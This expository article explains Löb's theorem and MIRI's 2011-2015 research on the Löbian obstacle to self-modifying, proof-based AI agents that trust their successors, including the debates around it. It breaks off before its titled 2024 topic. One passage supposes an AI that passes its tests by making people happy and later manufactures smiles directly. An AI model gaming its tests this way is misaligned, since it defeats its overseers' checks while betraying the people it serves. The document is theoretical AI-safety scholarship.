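# The Löbian obstacle, tiling agents and MIRI's 2024 turn away from technical research

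## What Löb's theorem says about a system that trusts its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, it is true" only for statements it also proves. From about 2011, a group of researchers treated this as a puzzle about artificial intelligence, because an agent that acts only on what it can prove seems unable to approve a successor that reasons as it does. They came to call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

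The group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's papers cited Löb's theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. His short answer, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), was that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

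### Formal systems and the provability statement

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference, which produce new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the main requirement is that an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and a computer can check it without interpreting the sentences. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the system T proves the sentence φ".

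Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number up), addition and multiplication, and for logical words such as "not", "if … then" and "for all". A handful of axioms govern the arithmetic symbols, such as that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that x + 0 = x. The remaining axioms are instances of induction: if 0 has some property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its language can express, so there are infinitely many, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

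PA has no symbols for "sentence" or "proof", but in 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to represent both as numbers. Each symbol is given a number, and a little number theory packs a sequence of numbers into a single one. Every sentence then has a code number, and so does every proof, since a proof is a sequence of sentences. Checking a proof becomes a calculation on code numbers, which PA can reproduce. So there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x. For any two particular numbers, PA proves either that the formula holds of them or that it does not.

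The provability statement □φ (read "box φ") is the sentence "there exists a number p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)", where ⌜φ⌝ is the code number of φ. Only this code number occurs in □φ, not the sentence φ itself. If a proof of φ exists, PA can confirm □φ by checking the number that encodes the proof, but if none exists, PA would have to rule out infinitely many numbers to refute □φ, and often it cannot.

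### Consistent, sound, provably sound

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so a system of arithmetic is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove an absurdity like 0 = 1, which logicians write as ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥") therefore expresses T's consistency in T's own language.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Assuming PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the new system is still consistent, because otherwise PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do. The new system also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in the new system. It therefore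 proves □⊥ without proving ⊥, which is why T ⊢ φ, a fact about the system, and □φ, a sentence inside it, need separate notation.

A system can also be sound without being able to prove that it is. Arithmetic cannot express "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence, because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle, which consists of the sentence □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. A system "trusts its own proofs" if it proves every sentence in this schema, where □ means provable in that same system.

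*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) offers experience as a reason to believe that PA is sound, since everything PA has proved so far has turned out to be true. We might hope to replace that experience with a proof in PA, at least for simple cases. Yudkowsky tries the sentence 1 + 2 = 5. PA refutes it, so the claim "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 1 + 2 = 5". Hardly anyone doubts this, but PA cannot prove it. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* states more generally that every instance of the schema "if PA proves φ, then φ" is true of the ordinary numbers, but if PA is consistent, it proves none of the instances in which φ is false.

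A system's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence that it is sound, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness. The schema is attractive because it would allow an inference from "a proof of φ exists" to φ itself, without the proof in hand.

### The three derivability conditions

Löb's argument uses only three properties of □. They hold for PA and for any system that extends it with a mechanically checkable list of axioms.

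- **If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.** Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable. The proof of φ has a code number, and T can check that number.
- **T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).** T proves that provability carries over from premises to conclusions. Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one gets a proof of ψ by writing the first two one after the other and adding ψ as a last line.
- **T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.** T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem inside T. Establishing it takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, by the estimate in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

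Löb simplified these conditions from a more awkward set in David Hilbert and Paul Bernays's 1939 textbook. The conditions matter because other ways of defining provability can behave differently. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant in which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code number. For a consistent system, Rosser's formula is true of exactly the same sentences as □. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the system can prove its own "consistency" if Rosser's formula replaces □. So the theorem depends on how a system represents its own proofs, not just on which sentences it proves.

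The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma, which supplies self-reference. For any property A that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), which means T proves that D holds exactly when D's own code number has property A. Smith (2009) proves this in a few lines in *Back to Basics*. PA can carry out the calculation that takes the code of a formula with one blank, writes that code into the formula's blank, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Let δ(x) be the formula "the output of this calculation on x has property A", and let D be the sentence formed by writing δ's own code into δ's blank. D then means that the output of the calculation on δ's code has property A, and that output is the code of D.

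T proves only that D has the same truth value as the sentence "D has property A", and the proof needs nothing more. Describing D as a statement about itself goes beyond what T proves.

### The proof

Löb's theorem: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". T can now prove each of the following lines.

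1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ). One half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). The first condition, applied to line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). The second condition, applied to line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). The second condition again.
6. □L → □□L. The third condition.
7. □L → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ. The assumption.
9. □L → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. L. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
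11. □L. The first condition, applied to line 10.
12. φ. From lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. With no special assumption, T proves that if L is provable, then so is φ. T has no general way to get from "φ is provable" to φ, and the assumption in line 8 provides that step. With it, T proves L, then proves that L is provable, and therefore proves φ.

The converse is trivial, because if T proves φ, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", since a conditional follows from its second half. So T proves an instance of its own soundness schema exactly when it proves the sentence that instance is about. Yudkowsky's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A proof in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, it is correct" would yield a proof of the conjecture.

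Löb had set out to answer a narrower question, which Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable in T. It isn't obvious that H is even true. But one half of the equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. Löb credited the general theorem to the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

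The proof closely follows a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents alongside it. Take a sentence S that reads "if S is true, Santa Claus is real". Suppose S is true. Then, as S states, Santa Claus is real if S is true. Since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus is real. This shows only that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. But that is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus is real. Philosophers call this Curry's paradox, and the same argument works for any conclusion.

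L is the same sentence with "provable" in place of "true". In everyday reasoning, we move freely from "S is true" to whatever S states. T can make the corresponding move from □φ to φ only if it proves □φ → φ, and otherwise the argument stops at line 7. This is why L is harmless, as Yudkowsky observes, although the English version is a paradox. It also shows why a system like PA cannot contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would satisfy both the three conditions and the whole soundness schema, so T would prove every sentence.

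### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Now let φ be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means "if a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction holds". Since ⊥ is false, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel had reached in 1931 by a different argument.

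Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and this derivation makes it look less like a trick. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then T plus the axiom ¬φ is consistent. In this larger system, ¬φ and □φ → φ imply ¬□φ, meaning that T has no proof of φ. T can prove that this is equivalent to the consistency of T plus ¬φ. So the larger system proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

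T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this principle to the basic rules for □ gives a logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability using only □ and words like "not" and "if". An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, so the same algorithm can answer questions of this form about what PA can prove.

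### A button that becomes safe by proof

Suppose the language of T also describes a machine with a button, and let Safe be the sentence "pressing the button is safe". T contains no information about what the button does, so it proves neither Safe nor its negation. A designer wants the system to be able to rely on proofs of safety without going through them again, and adds one axiom:

□′Safe → Safe

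Here □′ means provability in T′, the enlarged system that includes this axiom. The diagonal lemma makes this self-reference legitimate. The axiom looks cautious because it means only that the button is safe if there is a proof that it is safe.

T′ proves □′Safe → Safe because it is an axiom, and T′ meets the three derivability conditions because adding an axiom to T preserves them. So by Löb's theorem T′ proves Safe, without using any fact about the button. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in T′ to "if L is provable in T′, then the button is safe". T′ proves that if L is provable, then Safe is provable too, and the new axiom then gives Safe. T′ has therefore proved that if L is provable, the button is safe, which is equivalent to L. Since T′ proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and Safe follows.

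The proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "safe" either. If the designer had instead added the matching axiom for "pressing the button is not safe", the system would have proved that, and with both axioms it would be inconsistent. T′ proves exactly the same sentences as T with Safe as an extra axiom, so adding what looks like a modest rule about trusting proofs is equivalent to assuming that pressing the button is safe.

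The axiom becomes harmless if □ refers to the original system T, so that it reads "if T proves that the button is safe, then it is safe". If T is sound, this axiom is true, so the extended system is also sound and will not prove that a dangerous button is safe. The problem arises when the axiom covers proofs that may use the axiom itself.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, applied the theorem to people: "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust." This is too broad, since the theorem rules out only a blanket endorsement that extends to sentences the system has not proved. But similar reasoning applies outside arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, replaces "provable" with "known" and examines the formal logics that philosophers and game theorists use for rational agents. These usually include the axiom that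 whatever an agent knows is true, and some also imply that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If the language includes self-referential sentences such as L, an agent in the most common of these logics "knows" every sentence. For belief, merely requiring that an agent never believe a contradiction causes trouble. A defender can reply that the standard languages contain no sentences like L, and that the logics are fine without them. Ahrenbach answers that people do reason about such sentences, and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well.

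### What the theorem leaves possible

T can accept any specific proof it is given, but it cannot always infer φ from the assumption that a proof of φ exists. For every specific number n and every sentence φ, T proves "if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If n does not, T proves that it does not, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But when φ is not a theorem of T, T cannot prove the general version, "if some number is the code of a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ.

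The theorem also allows one system to prove that another is sound. ZFC, the standard system of set theory, can define truth for sentences of arithmetic and prove that PA is sound. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a principle of induction that goes beyond PA's own. Neither result will reassure someone who doubts PA, since each relies on assumptions that PA does not supply. But they show that the limit is on what a system can prove about itself, and that people may still have good grounds for believing PA is sound.

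In a 1951 lecture, Gödel pointed out that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct thereby also sees that it is consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. The natural response is to add the statement that they are consistent as a new axiom. Repeating this step, starting from a sound system T, produces a sequence of systems.

- **T+1** is T plus the soundness schema for T: every sentence "if T proves φ, then φ".
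- **T+2** is T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and so on for T+3, T+4 and every later T+n.
- **T+ω** combines them all. Its axioms are those of every T+n.

In each case □ refers to the system one step down, so the button argument does not apply. If T is sound, each step adds only true sentences, so every system on the ladder is sound. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* builds a similar ladder from ZFC with weaker steps, adding at each stage only the statement that the previous system is consistent. If T is consistent, any claim it proves of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" is true. If such a claim were false, some number would fail the test, and T would also prove that it fails, because the test is mechanical. T would then be inconsistent. For more complicated sentences, consistency is not enough, and one needs the soundness schema.

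On either ladder, a system can prove the soundness schema for each system below it but never its own. Moving to T+ω does not change this. Every proof uses finitely many axioms, so every proof in T+ω is already a proof in some T+n, and T+ω proves the soundness schema for each T+n separately. But T+ω is still a formal system with a mechanically checkable list of axioms, so Löb's theorem applies to it as it did to T, and the soundness schema for T+ω is only added in T+ω+1.

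## 2011–2013: how the theorem became a problem for self-modifying agents

An agent that acts only on proofs runs into this limit as soon as it considers changing its own code. The idea of such an agent is older than MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, wanted a general problem solver that could improve itself without human help. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

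### The Gödel machine

The machine runs in discrete steps. At each step it may receive an input from its environment, and some inputs count as rewards. Its utility at step t is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(t) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(end)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is an average over the ways the environment might behave. The machine's program, p, starts with two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine makes the switch. The replacement may change everything, including the proof searcher.

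The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the costs of computation, what the designers know about the environment, and the initial program. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every step is valid. Schmidhuber showed that any switch the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources. Leaving p as it is means continuing to search, so the value of that option already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

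Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine must ignore some useful rewrites whose usefulness it cannot prove. This did not seem serious, since humans can't do much without a proof either. But Löb's theorem causes trouble in a case that looks routine, where the machine considers replacing itself with a version that has a slightly different proof searcher. The value of the replacement depends on the rewrites it will make, and those depend on what it will prove. The natural argument is that the replacement will make only rewrites it has proved useful, so its rewrites will be useful. If the new searcher works from the same axioms as the old one, Löb's theorem blocks the step from "proved useful" to "useful".

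Some rewrites avoid the problem. If the machine can prove that a new subroutine gives the same answers as the old one in less time, it may be able to compare the two programs without determining whether the theorems they prove are true. The difficulty arises when the machine changes the part of its program that decides on further changes.

### From a talk to a draft paper

Yudkowsky presented the difficulty in a 2011 talk on open problems in "friendly AI", MIRI's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. He and Marcello Herreshoff worked on it further, and refined their results with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. After another workshop in April 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) announced a draft of about 20,000 words, aimed at mathematicians. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a revised draft in October,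 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design will approve successors of nearly the same design, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) explains the motivation in plain language. Fallenstein, a mathematician who attended the workshops, began from the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as good as humans at AI research could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Giving the first version good goals would not be enough if a later version could lose them. Fallenstein's toy model was an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. This AI will not give itself bad goals, because it can't prove that doing so would turn out well.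 But because of Löb's theorem, it also can't accept a new version with the same goals and the same standard of proof.

MIRI thought that keeping goals stable was a large part of the problem it had to solve. In October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three sceptics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) contains the transcript. Yudkowsky expected about 10 percent of the work to be specifying the right goals and the other 90 percent to be building the rest of the AI so that those goals kept working throughout self-improvement. Muehlhauser had moved from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year, partly because he believed no one else would do it.

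### An agent that builds another agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which the successor shares most of the original AI's code and runs on the same hardware. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) likewise considers an AI that sees its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment.

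In the simplest case, an agent A1 can build a second agent, A0, which then acts on the world. Both have the same goal G and reason in the same formal system T. A0 performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T that do(b) → G, where do(b) is the sentence "A0 performs action b". A1 follows the same rule, and building A0 is one of its possible actions, so it must first prove that building A0 will achieve G.

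1. If A1 builds A0, then for every action b, do(b) → □(do(b) → G). In words, A0 performs b only if T proves that b achieves the goal.
2. For every action b, □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G). If T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it.
3. So if A1 builds A0, every action that A0 performs achieves the goal.

Line 1 is a fact about A0's design, which A1 can establish by inspecting the code. For example, it might find that A0's motors stay off until a proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. The problem is line 2, which consists of instances of T's own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it already proves do(b) → G for that action. A1 therefore cannot trust A0's judgement on general grounds, and can complete the argument only if T already proves, for each action open to A0, that the action would achieve the goal.

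MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014) shows that someone outside the group recognised the same problem. Weaver, a mathematician, had written about several puzzles that arise when a rational agent reasons within fixed axioms and knows that a statement is provable from them. Weaver stressed that these "paradoxes" are highly counterintuitive but involve no outright contradiction.

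In the draft's example, an agent can write numbers into two registers, which are storage locations in a computer. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent earns $20. If it leaves the registers untouched, it gets nothing, and any other outcome costs it $1,000. With these stakes, writing an answer is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 98 percent sure the answer is correct.

Suppose A1 wants to leave this task to A0. A1 cannot be sure that A0 will find an answer, so a proof that A0 will either earn the $20 or do nothing should be enough. A0 writes down two numbers only after proving in T that they have the right sum and product. To rule out a loss, A1 has to exclude every wrong pair, such as 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. Proving in T that 3 × 5 is not 12 is easy but not enough, because A0 acts on proofs. A1 has to prove that T contains no proof that 3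 × 5 = 12. As with PA and 1 + 2 = 5, this cannot be proved in T if T is consistent. So A1 cannot rule out the $1,000 loss and will not build A0, even though A0 uses exactly the same standard as A1.

In a task this small, A1 could avoid the obstacle by designing A0 to add and multiply the two numbers before writing them down, and then proving that the arithmetic routines are correct. A1 would not need to assume anything about the truth of A0's theorems. The obstacle matters when no such routine can check whether an action achieves the goal. Building another agent is likely to be such an action, because the results depend on everything the new agent goes on to do.

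### Chains that run out

A1 can approve A0 if A1 reasons in a stronger system, such as T+1, where it can use line 2 as long as □ refers to proofs in T. (Since A1 has to reason about all possible actions together, T+1 needs a slightly stronger version of the schema that also covers statements with a variable: "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)".) An agent that reasons in T+1 can therefore approve successors that reason in T, but none that reason in T+1.

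Each new agent must therefore use a weaker system than its maker. An agent that reasons in T+3 can build one that reasons in T+2, which can build one that reasons in T+1, which can build one that reasons in T. The chain ends there, after three successors, because an agent that reasons in T cannot approve another that relies on proofs in T.

Starting with T+ω still allows only a finite chain of successors. An agent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but not one that also reasons in T+ω, so its choice of first successor limits the chain's length. If it picks T+1,000,000, there can be at most 1,000,001 successors. Starting higher does not remove the limit. An agent that reasons in T+ω+1 can build one that reasons in T+ω, but the next must drop to a finite level. The levels are indexed by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and every descending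 sequence of ordinals is finite.

Even if a chain of a trillion successors is long enough, the agents also lose mathematical ability along the way. Goodstein sequences show how. Take a whole number and write it in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. It eventually reaches zero, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

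Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove the general statement. PA+1 can, because PA proves that each individual case is provable in PA, and the soundness schema in PA+1 turns this into the general statement. Suppose an agent may run only programs that it can prove will always finish. If it reasons in PA+1, it can approve a program that takes any number from a user and computes that number's Goodstein sequence until it reaches zero. A successor that reasons in PA would have to reject the same program.

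Few practical programs depend on facts like this, so the loss might be tolerable for a long time. But this is a strange model of self-improvement, because every new version can prove less than the one that built it, and an agent has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

### Why A1 may not simply predict A0

The obstacle would disappear if A1 could work out in advance what A0 will do. In the register task, A1 could simulate A0, see that it writes 2 and 6, and check that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. A1 would never have to rely on a proof by A0 that A1 had not seen.

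Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this solution with the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to approve a successor by general reasoning, without predicting its particular actions. They named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that an author cannot work out exactly what a much smarter character would do. Under this principle, A1 may prove statements about all of A0's possible actions, such as that A0 never acts without a proof, but it is not allowed to work out which action A0 will choose.

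The principle is needed because an agent that approves only successors whose actions it can predict is limited to successors that choose no better than it does. If A1 can foresee each of A0's choices, then A1 could have made those choices itself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well.

Prediction also takes a lot of computation once A0 can observe things that A1 can't. A1 then has to work out what A0 would do for every possible combination of sensor readings. Thirty on/off sensors have more than a billion combinations. If A0 may build agents of its own, A1 has to predict their actions too.

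### Why use proofs at all?

None of this shows that anyone would build an AI that acts only on proofs, and the draft does not claim that the Löbian obstacle will prevent people from building AI. In the discussion below the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone able to build a friendly AI would by default not have been troubled by the Löb problem. The problem gave researchers something precise to work on, but Yudkowsky wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on it directly would bring anyone closer to a friendly AI.

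Yudkowsky compared the draft to a description of perfect chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but no computer could run it, and knowing how to write it is not nearly enough to build Deep Blue. But someone who could not describe perfect play even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a good player with limited power. By analogy, anyone who cannot solve the simple problems in the draft must be far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted that the analogy might not hold.

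The argument for proofs in particular is that small risks add up. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein considered an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give its goals a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites. If the risk were one in a million per rewrite, and the risks were independent, its goals would almost certainly not survive. Testing cannot easily establish such low risks, especially for a program that will become far more capable than anything its makers can simulate. Relying on many proofs doesn't add risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, everything proved from them is true.

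Fallenstein expected an AI to prove theorems about all its own components, but not about external objects such as chairs, or about whether its actions would turn out well in the real world. The AI might prove how its program would behave on an ideal computer, then use probabilities and error correction to deal with real hardware. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly because it takes so much computation and human work. Fallenstein answered that future AIs would be smarter than people and would not tire of the work.

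Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that proofs were the only way to control risk over so many steps. In the discussion of the June draft, Steinhardt suggested using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their current value. Fallenstein worked out a version of the idea. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's condition, where 0 means a catastrophe from which it can never recover. Suppose that no rewrite lowers the expected value of X. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value never falls below 0.99. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value cannot exceed the probability that X is above 0. The AI therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many times it is rewritten.

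The calculation is correct, but Fallenstein thought it mostly restated the problem, since no one had specified what X would measure or how to keep it from falling. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can still suggest new approaches, such as having an AI accept a risk only if it expects to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. Steinhardt also objected to treating self-modification as a separate topic, since any system that learns already modifies itself. Steinhardt expected researchers to solve most of these problems as a side effect of more basic work on AI, but still thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach.

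A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Jonah objected more generally that there might be ten billion ways to model a future AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to prove relevant. Jonah argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. Yudkowsky replied that mathematical ideas often carry over from one design to another, so researchers don't have to guess the right design in advance. He added that he would also be interested if someone showed how one economy could build another while preserving a fixed set of basic prices. Theoretical research often does work as Yudkowsky described, but his reply doesn't show that Löb's theorem in particular was a good place to start.

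The October meeting also brought out a disagreement about statistical guarantees. Besides Steinhardt, the sceptics were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Amodei asks whether the complexity of a general AI is a reason to try harder for formal guarantees or to give them up and think statistically. Steinhardt favoured the statistical approach. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees as long as conditions stay the same. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from the same barrel is probably safe. But he argued that a superintelligent AI would operate in conditions that its makers had never tested.

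Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. It passes every test, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it no longer has a reason to make anyone happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such brittle goals would have failed long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal. This is a strong argument against relying on past behaviour alone, but a proof that the AI would preserve its goal would not have helped these programmers, because the goal was wrong from the start.

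### Steinhardt's scheme and MIRI's answer

The most detailed argument about the obstacle itself took place in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), which cited MIRI's results as evidence that theorists overlook easy discoveries. Steinhardt thought that MIRI was overselling its work and had not considered concrete cases. In his view, people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem, and researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about software even though no general method can decide such questions for every program.

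Christiano, whose work Muehlhauser had praised, agreed that the post overstated its significance but defended the question. He argued that no one had a formal account of the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality," and that people's ability to reason this way does not explain how they do it. Fallenstein objected to the comparison with program analysis because MIRI's argument concerned one step, from "my successor will act only on proofs of safety" to "my successor will be safe". MIRI had never argued that some safe programs lack a proof of safety, or that no method can check every program.

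Steinhardt then proposed a simple scheme for stable self-modification. An AI repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates the resulting utility. It may replace the procedure that chooses actions only if it can show that, from some point on, the new procedure will always yield more utility than the old one. This is hard to show for an arbitrary procedure, but the AI can propose only procedures that are easy to analyse. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list the moves between them. The list must include every possible move, but may also include impossible ones. A computer can then check the finite diagram completely. Alternatively, Steinhardt suggested, the AI could require a proof of safety with every proposed change.

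Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI had started with this last suggestion. Steinhardt believed the scheme was safe because a change that comes with a proof of safety is safe. An AI building another AI with the same rule needs to make the same inference, but Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same formal system. Checking each successor's behaviour in detail would avoid this step, but Fallenstein did not think it could work over a long series of improvements. The first AI can't examine the design of the millionth, because a far more capable AI will have created it using principles the first does not understand. The first AI can only reason that each AI in the series builds safe successors because its own maker did the same.

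A successor whose behaviour fits into a finite diagram, like Steinhardt's, can be approved without trusting its proofs. Many useful changes are like that, such as another commenter's example of replacing a slow method of sorting a list with a faster one. But the diagram does not cover a successor that will design further successors by methods its maker cannot follow, and it was unclear whether a real AI would ever have to approve such a successor on the basis of a proof. Steinhardt wanted concrete examples, and knew of none from experience in AI and software verification. Fallenstein could describe simple formal agents that run into the obstacle, but not a realistic AI that does, because no one yet knew how to build a general AI of any kind.

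To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through a billion small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with very different values or to stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change without formal proofs. Steinhardt thought human reasoning might not be reliable enough for this, but was optimistic because its existence suggested that there could be a similar kind of reasoning that avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt confirmed, with some hedges, that this was the main point of disagreement. Fallenstein thought such reasoning might exist but doubted that AI researchers would find it by accident, and thought it more promising to look for something close to ordinary logic.

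## 2012–2015: attempts to solve the problem within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft lists four things that a solution to the Löbian obstacle should make possible, and gives two constructions that get around Löb's theorem but have drawbacks. Over the next two years, MIRI's researchers and a few outsiders looked for constructions with less serious drawbacks. They also found a second paradox, which affects agents that trust their successors too readily, and implemented one of the constructions in proof-checking software.

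### Four tests

The draft's main requirement is indefinitely tiling trust, meaning that an agent should be able to start an unlimited chain of successors whose reasoning never falls below some fixed strength. The sequence of systems from T+3 down to T does not meet this requirement.

Another requirement is that whenever an agent's system proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable", it should also prove "for every n, φ(n)". The statement about Goodstein sequences that PA cannot prove has this second form.

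The draft also includes a requirement for reflective trust, the ability of an agent to rely on a proof it knows it could produce. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a case where a short argument shows that a proof exists, but the proof is too long to write out. An agent that may act only on the finished proof cannot act, even though it knows the proof exists.

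Naturalistic trust extends this to other reasoners in the world. Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns □A but cannot infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (Demski, 2015), which summarizes discussions at a MIRI workshop, describes an agent with the same problem with its own past proofs. The agent proves a difficult theorem and writes the result in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it learns only that it once had a proof.

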